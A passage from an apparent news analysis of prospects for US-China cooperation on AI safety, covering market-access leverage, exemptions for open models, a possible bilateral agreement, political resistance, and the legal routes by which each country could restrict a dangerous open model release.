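MacCarthy thinks cooperation could go further if it stays narrow and technical, as it has in police work against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He argues that the US would have more leverage if foreign models had to meet its safety rules to enter the American market. Exempting open models from those rules reduces that leverage.

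Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, thinks an agreement between the US and China, plus countries that would follow their lead, would be enough at first. This would cover most leading developers, open and closed, though Mistral would be free to continue unless the EU joined.

Neither government has made such an agreement easy. Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", The Standard reports. The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's first essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold China back through technological barriers. Chinese officials may well see it the same way, since he asks China to cooperate on safety while the US restricts China's chip supply.

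If the two governments agreed to hold back a dangerous open model, China might find it easier to comply, because its proposed export controls would already require a licence for new releases of restricted models. The US would first have to pass a new law or narrow the exclusion for published material, and then defend the change in court.
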